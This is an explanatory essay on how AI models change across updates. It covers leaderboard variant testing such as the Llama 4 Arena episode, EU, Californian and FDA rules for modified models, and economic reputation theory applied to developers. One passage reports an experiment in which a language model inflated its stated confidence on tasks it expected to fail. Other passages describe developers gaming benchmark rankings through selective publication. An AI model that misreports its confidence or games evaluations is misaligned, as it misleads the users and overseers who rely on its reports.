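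LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to voters. In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena released, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. When LMArena adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models' scores are often small, so a large drop in rank can exaggerate the difference in quality. Even so, someone who chose the standard Maverick because of the 1417 score would have been relying on another model's record.

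Meta had also privately tested 27 variants in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied data from two million Arena contests. The count rises to 43 when it includes variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private variants. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

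Selective publication makes a clean record much less convincing. A variant that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. If a developer tests 27 such variants separately, there is a 73% chance that at least one will pass all 100. The developer can then publish a clean record for a model no better than the other 26.

Arena scores have the same problem, because they reflect both a model's quality and luck in its votes. If 27 identical variants each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and the developer may have used the site to find its best model, but the published score doesn't show how much of the lead is luck.

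Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the scores were statistically compatible, but a developer could still have published the higher one and gained four places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

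The size of the advantage is in dispute. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 20 variants adds about 50 points, though their summary gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It puts the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because LMArena runs the site and some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to it.

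LMArena also denies that it favoured large companies or kept the policy secret. It says it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and any developer could submit several variants. It adds that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison replies that this still lets a company test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score, without the public ever learning how the others did.

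Frequent testing may also help a developer by giving it more of the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data, increasing its share of the training mixture from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

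Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena plans a smaller change. If a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. New votes would remove the luck from the winning score. They would not have solved the problem with Maverick, because the experimental version differed from the standard one, and more votes would only have made the experimental version's score more precise.

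## When do regulators and developers treat an updated model as a new one?

When a model is updated, someone has to decide whether the new version is similar enough to the old one for the old test results to still apply. Folio's maker can decide this for itself. For software that screens job applicants or sorts hospital patients, the law increasingly sets the rule. The largest AI developers have also published their own rules.

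### Systems and models in EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. An update can therefore create a legally new system while the model inside it remains the old one.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses, including hiring, border control and medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system "should be considered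 to be a new AI system".

Whether an updated system counts as new depends largely on what the provider planned. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside its hiring software with a newer version, which significantly changes the software's accuracy. If the original assessment anticipated the replacement and the new version stays within the limits set there, the software is still the same system. If not, it may be a new one. Two vendors could therefore make the same replacement and only one would need a new assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice about how many future changes to cover in the original assessment.

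When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to its product rules, says manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This works well for a lift with a new door, but the maker of a retrained language model may have to run the old tests again to find out which results still hold. Schnurr wants the European Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

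These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act covers when one system becomes a different system over time, but Ferrario (2026) points out in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that it has no test for whether two systems on sale today count as the same. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two airports nearly identical face-recognition systems and charges much more for the faster one. Officials consider them equivalent because passengers are queuing anyway, but the vendor disagrees. This matters more after an accident, when authorities must decide whether a fix for one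 system should extend to the others. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer reuse clinical data from an equivalent device if it can show technical, biological and clinical similarity. Stand-alone high-risk AI systems have no such rule. Ferrario suggests comparing their function and trustworthiness, but providers don't yet report trustworthiness in the standard way this requires.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define "the same model" much more broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards produces the same model. So a retraining like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not create a new model. But the provider must keep the model's documentation up to date, and providers of the most advanced models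 must keep assessing their risks. These duties continue because the updated model counts as the same one, even if it behaves differently.

### When somebody else modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

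If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a fallback. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in the systemic-risk category, and the fallback for that category is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is one-sixth of the threshold in this example.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold, and that a developer whose modification exceeds it has to document only their own changes and new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, that developer also takes on the full systemic-risk duties under the guidelines.

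The computing power used in training can be a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changed, and the European Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

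### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lets evidence carry over to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires (encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) and doesn't need to publish summaries of its safety documents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

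The comparison uses benchmark scores and features such as the model's architecture. A developer rarely has this information about a competitor's model, so evidence mostly carries over between models from the same company. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. A developer can therefore reuse a parent model's evidence more easily for a small distilled model than for an improved successor. A model with the same scores might still have become more willing to deceive people. To exclude such a model, the code also requires that the developer know of no difference likely to increase the risk.

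Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the EU's AI Office told developers in July 2026 that observing how people use a released model can inform the risk assessment. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

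### California leaves the definition to developers

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The report, which can be a system card, covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

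Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", a term the law does not define. It can set a lenient criterion but then has to follow it, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer violates its framework.

### What developers test, and what they promise customers

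The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as new features, if these mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers small updates and distilled models if they are unexpectedly capable. OpenAI has to test an update at least briefly to know whether it is.

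Anthropic and Google DeepMind first used numerical thresholds to decide when a changed model needed a new evaluation. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

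Both companies later replaced the numbers with judgement. Google's September 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied on regular Risk Reports, with further analysis if the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report.

All these triggers are mainly based on new capabilities. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o flattered people more but wasn't much more capable, so it could have set off none of them. System cards are also a poor sign of change, because companies usually write them for named releases and may not update them for a new snapshot, as with the later versions of GPT-4.

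A dated snapshot offers customers the firmest promise, but it covers only the weights and ends when the provider retires the model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. With 60 days' notice, Folio's maker would have to run 50 test payments a day to get 3,000 clean ones from the successor before the old model disappeared. Notice for aliases is shorter. Google promises in its Gemini API documentation to give two weeks' notice by email before a "latest" alias moves to another version. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT but specified no notice period.

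### Approving future changes in advance

A maker of medical software in the United States normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices says that a plan should contain:

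- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release of updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications might affect one another.

The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version misses a pass mark, the plan does not cover it.

US law also prevents a gradual decline from going unnoticed across successive products. Manufacturers often bring a new medical device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one altered under the plan. A rule for AI models would need a similar fixed baseline. If the rule instead allowed each update to be half a percentage point less accurate than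 the one before, ten updates could lower a product's accuracy from 95% to 90% without breaking it.

The list of modifications is harder to adapt to language models. The maker of a scan reader can describe retraining it on more scans, but a company that rents a language model has little idea what its developer will change next. A rule for language models would therefore have to rely more on the protocol. The protocol would need to specify the tasks, a minimum score for each important group of users, who runs the tests, and what happens to a version that fails. It would also need to cover conduct, such as staying within authorised limits.

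### The 737 MAX as an updated 737

Aircraft regulators let a manufacturer amend an old approval, called a type certificate, to cover a new aircraft derived from an earlier one. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967. Older standards can generally still apply to parts that a change does not affect, much as old test results can remain valid under the Blue Guide.

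The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. During flight testing, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the increase. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft repeatedly, and 346 people died in the crashes.

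Treating the 737 MAX as a derivative was one cause of the crashes, and Boeing also misjudged how quickly pilots would react. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that regulators should assess each change for its effects on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

AI products can fail in the same way. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first program improves its accuracy under an approved change plan. The second program, though unchanged, may then work less well because the new estimates differ from those its maker tested it with.

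A rule for models would therefore have to require tests of connected products as well as the changed model. It would also have to make the regulator reopen the approval if a change grows after review, as MCAS did.

### One update under the EU, Californian and FDA rules

A hypothetical program called Sift uses a frontier model to read emergency-department notes and move urgent patients up the queue. The model's developer trains a second version with 2% of the computing power used to train the first, and Sift's maker switches to it. Sift now catches 94% of urgent cases, up from 91%, but among patients over 80 the figure falls from 90% to 86%.

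Suppose Sift counts as a high-risk medical device in the EU and needs FDA authorisation in the United States. Suppose also that the EU assessment and the FDA plan both allowed new model versions as long as Sift caught at least 88% of urgent cases in every age group.

| Rules | Who has to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The model's developer | It is the same model, so the developer updates the documentation and continues to assess risks |
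| EU, high-risk systems (from 2 August 2028) | Sift's maker | Sift is outside its planned limits and probably counts as a new system, which needs a new assessment |
| California, SB 53 | The model's developer | It publishes a report if its own criterion treats the second version as new or substantially modified |
| FDA change plan | Sift's maker | The plan does not cover the switch, so the maker must fix the problem, keep the first version or apply again |

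If Sift had caught 89% of urgent cases among patients over 80, its maker could have switched without a new assessment or application, even though Sift would still have become slightly worse for those patients. If another company had done the extra training, that company would not have become the model's provider under the Commission's rough test, since 2% is far below a third. Sift's maker can avoid the problem by keeping the first version, but only until the developer retires it.

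## Can reputation discipline an agent whose type can change?

Update rules specify when a developer must retest a changed model. Reputation can give the developer a reason to take care even where no rule applies, if careless work would lose it future business. In Tadelis's example of two sales a month apart, this worked because the buyer knew the same seller would be there for the second sale. Since 1982, economists have worked out what happens when dealings last much longer, when customers see results but not effort, and when a different agent may take over under the same name.

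### Imitating an agent that always behaves well

The theory began with a puzzle about a chain store. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town. In the last town there are no later rivals to scare off, so the chain will share. Rivals can work this out, so a price war in the 19th town wouldn't deter the last rival, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Yet most people would expect a chain to fight its early rivals to keep others away.

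*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) describes how David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the puzzle in 1982. They assumed that rivals see a small chance that the chain is a "tough" type, which always fights, even at a loss. If an ordinary chain shared the first town, it would reveal that it was ordinary, and every later rival would enter. Fighting keeps rivals unsure of its type. Economists call an agent that always acts in one fixed way a commitment type, and an agent that weighs gains and losses a normal type.

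Mailath illustrates the idea with a firm that can work carefully or carelessly and a customer who can buy a premium or a basic product.

| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works carefully | Firm gets 2, customer gets 3 | Firm gets 0, customer gets 2 |
| Firm works carelessly | Firm gets 3, customer gets 0 | Firm gets 1, customer gets 1 |

The firm gets 1 more by being careless than by being careful, whatever the customer buys. In a single sale, the customer expects carelessness and buys the basic product, so each gets 1. If the firm had been careful and the customer had bought the premium product, the firm would have got 2 and the customer 3.

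If the firm serves a new customer every month without end, taking care can be profitable because later customers can respond to what earlier ones received. But customers may expect carelessness forever, and then the firm has no reason to take care. A small chance that the firm is a commitment type rules out this outcome if the firm is patient enough.

### What a patient agent can earn

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the general result, in 1989 and 1992, that a sufficiently patient agent earns nearly as much as it would if it could publicly bind itself to good behaviour. In Mailath's example, a binding promise to work carefully would bring the firm 2 per sale.

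The proof is simplest when customers can see how carefully the firm worked for earlier customers. Suppose they initially believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the firm is committed, meaning that it always works carefully. A customer does better with the premium product if the chance of careful work is above one half, so anyone who buys the basic product must think the chance is one half or less. A committed firm would be certain to work carefully, so if the firm does work carefully after such a purchase, the belief that it is committed at least doubles by Bayes' rule. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that customers cannot keep being surprised in this way. After nine such surprises, their belief that the firm is committed is at least 0.001 × 2⁹ = 0.512, and from then on they buy the premium product.

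A normal firm can therefore work carefully every time and lose at most nine premium sales. If a payoff next month is worth δ times the same payoff now, the firm's average payoff is at least 2δ⁹. This lower bound is 1.98 when δ is 0.999 and 1.83 when δ is 0.99, but only 0.77 when δ is 0.9. That is less than the firm would earn by always being careless, so the argument gives an impatient firm no reason to start working carefully.

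Customers often see only whether the work succeeded. Suppose careful work succeeds 80% of the time and careless work 40%. If customers knew that the firm was normal, it could average at most 1.5, because they would sometimes have to punish it for bad luck to keep it working carefully. If customers think the firm might be a commitment type, a patient enough firm can again earn close to 2.

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee no longer holds if customers think the only possible alternative to a normal firm is one that is always careless.

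### Why such reputations fade

The guarantee applies to the firm's average payoff as calculated on its first day. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) finds that customers who see only imperfect evidence of effort eventually learn that a normal firm is normal.

Suppose instead that customers stayed unsure forever. The normal firm's results would then have to look the same as a committed firm's, so the firm would have to keep working carefully. But by that time customers have seen so many results that one more failure hardly changes their minds. The firm therefore puts in a little less effort, since doing so barely harms its reputation. Each lapse is too small to notice, but together they produce a record that a committed firm would not have.

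If customers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, and a reputation could last. Cripps and colleagues therefore treat imperfect evidence as the critical assumption. Their result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because a firm that discounts the future initially gives little weight to what happens after its reputation has faded. Later customers may care a good deal about that period, and Cripps and colleagues suggest that customers might have preferences about whether they buy early or late.

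They conclude that a theory of lasting reputation needs some way for uncertainty about types to be "continually replenished".

### Managers and firms that may have changed

In Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers, employers pay a manager according to how talented they think the manager is, which they judge from results. Neither side knows the manager's talent at first. A young manager works especially hard to look talented, but the extra effort fades as employers become sure of their estimate. If talent can change, employers never become entirely sure, and the manager keeps a reason to work hard.

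In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2000), Mailath and Samuelson study firms that may be competent or inept, and ask which of them would buy an established name. Their later survey presents a simplified version of the model without the trade in names. An inept firm always works carelessly, but a competent one can choose to take care, and its reason for doing so is to show that it isn't inept. Customers pay the expected value of the product, so a firm earns more when they think it is probably competent and careful.

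Suppose first that the firm never changes, and that careful work succeeds 80% of the time and careless work 20%. One success then cancels one failure, so each success raises customers' opinion of the firm by one level and each failure lowers it by one. If the firm is careful at one level, it must also be careful at the next level up, because otherwise it would be working to reach a level where customers expect carelessness and pay the lowest price. So if it is ever careful, it is careful at every higher level. But at very high levels, customers are so sure of the firm that even a long series of failures would barely lower the price. The firm would therefore stop taking care there, which contradicts the previous step. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that the firm never takes care.

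Now suppose that in each period a new, possibly inept firm might take over without customers noticing. Mailath and Samuelson mention that this could stand for the loss of a key employee or a disruption in supplies. Customers can no longer become completely sure of the firm, so recent results always affect the price. If taking care costs little enough, a competent firm can now have a reason to do so in every period.

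This argument applies only when customers' behaviour depends solely on their current belief about the firm. If all customers could agree to pay the lowest price for several months after a failure, even a firm they knew to be competent could have a reason to take care. Mailath and Samuelson exclude such agreements because customers often see only their own results and cannot coordinate.

### A ceiling on belief

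The effect of hidden replacement on users' beliefs is easy to calculate. Suppose that good versions of a model fail on 1% of jobs and bad versions on 20%, and that a new version is equally likely to be good or bad. If b is the belief that the version is good, then after one success it becomes

0.99b / (0.99b + 0.80(1 − b)).

Each success multiplies the odds that the version is good by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. Twenty successes in a row raise even odds to about 71 to 1, a probability of about 0.986.

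Now suppose that each job is followed by a 10% chance that the provider silently replaces the version with a fresh draw. The belief about the next job is then

0.9 × (belief after the latest result) + 0.1 × 0.5.

| Successes in a row | Belief that the next version is good, with no replacement | With a 10% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.758 |
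| 20 | 0.986 | 0.791 |
| 40 | 0.9998 | 0.794 |

The last column stops rising when one more success adds exactly as much confidence as the chance of replacement takes away. At that point b satisfies

b = 0.9 × 0.99b / (0.80 + 0.19b) + 0.05.

Multiplying both sides by 0.80 + 0.19b and collecting terms gives

0.19b² − 0.1005b − 0.04 = 0,

and the positive solution is about 0.794. No run of successes that starts from even odds can lift the belief above this.

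Even a user who was certain that the current version was good could be only 95% confident about the next job. The ceiling on confidence is lower than that because the user can never be certain, as the version behind the latest success may itself have arrived recently. At the ceiling, the user should expect about a 4.9% chance that the next job fails, compared with 1.3% after 20 successes from a version that cannot change.

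The ceiling also depends on how often replacement happens and how likely the replacement is to be good. If the chance of replacement is 1%, the ceiling is 0.974. If the chance stays at 10% but nine in ten replacements are good, it is 0.963. Updates therefore harm users' predictions much less when a provider rarely releases a bad version than when the quality of each new version is uncertain.

Hidden replacement makes prediction worse, but it can strengthen discipline. Suppose that in Mailath and Samuelson's model a careful firm has the good version's failure rate and a careless firm has the bad version's. A success is worth $100 to the customer. When belief is at the ceiling, another success keeps the price at about $95, while a failure cuts it to about $84. If the firm's type cannot change, then after 40 successes a failure leaves the price only 7 cents lower than another success would.

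Care makes success 19 percentage points more likely. At the ceiling, it therefore raises the next expected price by about $2.16, or $1.94 after allowing for the 10% chance that a new firm has taken over by then. If firms were never replaced, care would raise the next expected price by just over one cent.

### How rare should replacement be?

Christopher Phelan (2006) used hidden replacement to explain why governments may repeatedly win and betray public trust. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, the agent is either committed to good conduct or an opportunist, and people can see what it does. Bad conduct reveals an opportunist, so people's only hope is that a committed successor has just replaced it.

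If the chance of replacement is 10% and half of all newcomers are committed, the estimated probability that the agent is committed is 5% after a betrayal. It rises to 14%, 30% and then 59% with each period of good conduct. While it is below 50%, an opportunist behaves well some of the time, but less often as trust grows. Once it passes 50%, the opportunist always cheats, and the estimate falls back to 5%. A recent run of good conduct is therefore a poor guide to what an opportunist will do next.

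*Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) revisits the chain store, with a type that switches at random between tough and weak. If the type switches too often, rivals learn nothing useful from the store's past, and it cannot maintain a reputation for toughness. If the type lasts longer, rivals alternate between periods of staying out and periods of entering. Even an extremely patient store may earn less than it could by publicly committing to a strategy.

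Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, found conditions under which an agent can do almost as well as with public commitment, however long the game has lasted and whatever its record. Let r be the chance of replacement in each period and μ the chance that a newcomer is committed. The lower limit on a normal agent's payoff depends on

E = (1 − δ) ln(1/(rμ)) + ln(1/(1 − r)).

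The guaranteed payoff approaches the payoff from commitment as E approaches zero. The first term reflects the payoff the agent loses while winning customers over from their lowest possible belief. That belief never falls to zero, because however bad the record, there is always at least a chance rμ that a committed newcomer has just arrived. The second term grows with the chance of replacement, because past conduct reveals less about an agent that may have changed.

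The table shows E when half of all newcomers are committed.

| Chance of replacement per period | E for an impatient agent (δ = 0.9) | E for a patient agent (δ = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.108 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.015 |
| 1 in a million | 1.45 | 0.015 |

For the patient agent, a 10% replacement rate is too high, while rates of 1% and one in a million work about equally well. For the impatient agent, rarer replacement weakens the guarantee, because customers can become almost certain that the agent is normal, and changing their minds then takes longer than the agent is willing to wait.

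Ekmekci and colleagues add that their conditions hold if the parties deal very frequently. Each dealing then carries only a tiny chance that the agent will be replaced, and the next comes so soon that the agent hardly discounts it. This seems to suit AI models, which may handle millions of requests between updates. But a million conversations in one afternoon do not count as a million rounds if the public learns the results only at the end of the month.

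### The reputation trap

Replacement can also bring a better agent, but a bad reputation may remain. In *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021), this happens because people avoid an agent with a bad reputation, so few of them find out when it improves.

In Levine's model, good agents always take care, bad agents never do, and normal agents choose whether to. Customers cannot see when a new agent takes over. The next customers learn how the agent behaved if it was hired, but with only a small probability, π, if it was not. Customers hire after good news and stay away after bad news or no news.

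Suppose being hired is worth 1 to the agent, taking care costs c, and the agent has a chance δ of lasting another period. If good conduct becomes known with probability p, taking care pays when

δp(1 − c) > (1 − δ)c.

Let δ be 0.9 and c be 0.5. An agent with a good name is sure to have its conduct noticed, so p is 1. The left side is then 0.45 and the right side is 0.05, so taking care is worthwhile. For an agent with a bad name, p equals π. If π is 5%, the left side is 0.0225, which is less than 0.05, so taking care is not worthwhile.

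Two identical normal agents can therefore behave in opposite ways because of events long before either arrived. An agent that replaces a good one inherits a good name and keeps it, while an agent that replaces a bad one never tries to recover. Customers are right to avoid the second agent because it is careless, but it would be careful if they trusted it. With these numbers, this trap is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which nobody gains by changing course alone, if types change rarely enough.

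A good agent eventually escapes because it takes care even when doing so isn't in its interest. If π is 5%, it waits 20 periods on average before anyone hears about its care. After that, even normal successors maintain the good reputation. A normal agent would try to escape by itself if π were above about 11%.

### Is the model or its developer the long-run player?

In nearly all of these theories, replacement is a chance event outside the agent's control. Different results apply to an AI developer, because it decides when to replace a version and knows that it has done so even if its users do not.

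If each model version is treated as the agent, reputation theory is useful mainly for prediction. Results about building and exploiting a reputation do not apply directly, because fixed weights cannot respond to complaints. The belief ceiling still applies as long as updates appear random to users. If the provider mostly replaces versions that have started to fail, a run of successes also suggests that no replacement has happened, so the true ceiling is higher.

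A model may still respond to incentives described in its prompt. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested this with a language model that reported its confidence before each task. A user could pay a small fee to delegate the task or do it herself at greater cost. If a task is worth $10, doing it herself takes $4 of effort and the fee is $1, delegating makes sense when the model's chance of success is above 70%. The model received the fee even if it failed, but the user would remember the failure. If she did not delegate, she learned nothing about how well the model would have done.

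Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If users assumed that every report was honest, they would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the language model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. It exaggerated more when the instructions gave more weight to the current fee, which shows some sensitivity to reputation. But it exaggerated to a similar degree whether its reputation was fragile or secure, and somewhat less than predicted where the theory said it would always exaggerate. Arghal and colleagues think it underestimated how safe its reputation was. They calculate that such reporting would eliminate 68% of the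 gains from delegation, mostly because the reports lack information that even a sophisticated user could not recover. A deployed model will often have less information about its future than this one did, because its context may not indicate whether the same user will return.

Most of the theory fits better if the developer is treated as the agent and each version as its product. *Trust or Check?* (2026) takes this approach in a repeated game where developers choose whether to pay the extra cost of building safe systems, and users learn from past performance. The developer's type is then a trait that lasts across versions, such as how much it cares about testing.

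| Result | Does it apply to a developer? |
|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Levine: patience can secure nearly the payoff from commitment | Yes, if users can see the relevant failures and think the developer might be committed |
| Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson: reputations fade | Yes, unless changes at the company renew users' doubts |
| Mailath and Samuelson: hidden replacement can sustain care | For changes such as the loss of key staff, but not for updates that the developer chooses |
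| Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson: rare replacement preserves reputation | With the same restriction |
| Levine: a bad name can outlast its cause | Yes, if people who avoid the developer hear little about its new models |

These results also assume that the agent keeps its name. Gatta and colleagues separate misconduct that lowers a rating from misconduct that wipes out the whole record, a distinction that matters more when an agent can easily take a new name.

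In the theory's terms, a developer that earns a record with an expensive version and then quietly serves a cheaper one has chosen careless work. If the cheaper version fails 1.5% of the time instead of 1%, 1,000 jobs will produce about 15 failures instead of 10, a difference users could easily attribute to chance. Cripps and colleagues' argument implies that a developer will find such savings most tempting after a long good record. Tests that detect changes in the weights would make the switch easier to notice.

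In Mailath and Samuelson's model, doubt is useful because it keeps recent results important to customers, which gives the firm a reason to take care. An announced update can have the same effect, so the model doesn't imply that developers should update silently. If users return to even odds when they hear of a new version, one early failure cuts their belief that it is good from 50% to about 5%. The developer then has a strong reason to test the version before release. If it does well, users can also build up confidence in it, which they can't do when updates are silent. This incentive to take care weakens later, when a long run of successes means that a single failure does almost no harm to the developer's reputation.

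Users can also replace a developer by switching to a competitor. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model this kind of choice with voters and politicians in *Replacement and Reputation*. Good politicians always work, while opportunists work only if it helps them stay in office. When working is easy, results reveal effort well and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which everyone always works. But in other equilibria, opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. Voters may then dismiss a politician with an above-average record because they expect an opportunist with that record to work less than a newcomer.

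Kartik and colleagues find that voters eventually settle on a good politician when incentives are too weak to make opportunists work all the time. Selection succeeds in the long run because the incentives fail to discipline opportunists fully. The result would carry over only loosely to AI, since voters in the model can always draw a fresh candidate from the pool, but few developers build frontier models. It also depends on a politician's type never changing, so that a good choice stays good.

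Independent testing may be the best way for a developer to escape Levine's trap, because it can reveal an improvement even if most customers stay away. In the earlier example, raising the chance that good work becomes known from 5% to just over 11% would be enough to escape. Blind votes such as Chatbot Arena's are well suited to revealing improvements, but they would help less if the developer had a reputation for handling customers' data carelessly, because voters can't judge that from a model's answers.

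## What happens when a bad name can be dropped and a good one bought?

In Levine's reputation trap, a bad name keeps customers away even after the agent behind it has improved. An operator who can take a new name can escape this trap. If Folio's maker had a bad record, it could delete the product and relaunch the same software under another name, which economists call whitewashing. A richer operator could buy a good name that somebody else had built up. Both are much easier with software than with a restaurant.

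### Why honest newcomers pay for whitewashing

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick model a large population whose members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free at any time. If people treated newcomers as well as established players, a cheat could take a new name after every betrayal and lose nothing.

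Much cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a record. Anyone who drops a bad name then has to go through that treatment again. But newcomers who have never cheated face the same treatment, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats with new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that, if players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement supports significantly more cooperation.

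Tadelis's example of online sales gives an idea of how large the dues must be. An honest sale earns the seller $10 and cheating earns $15. Suppose sales continue every month, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents today, and buyers pay D dollars less for the first sale under a new name. A seller who cheats gains $5 now but has to accept the discount next month, so honesty pays when

0.9D ≥ 5.

The discount D must be at least $5.56, so even an honest newcomer can charge no more than $9.44 for an item that normally sells for $15. The buyer gains what the newcomer loses, but in Friedman and Resnick's game, established players cheat newcomers, and the two players together end up with less than if both had cooperated.

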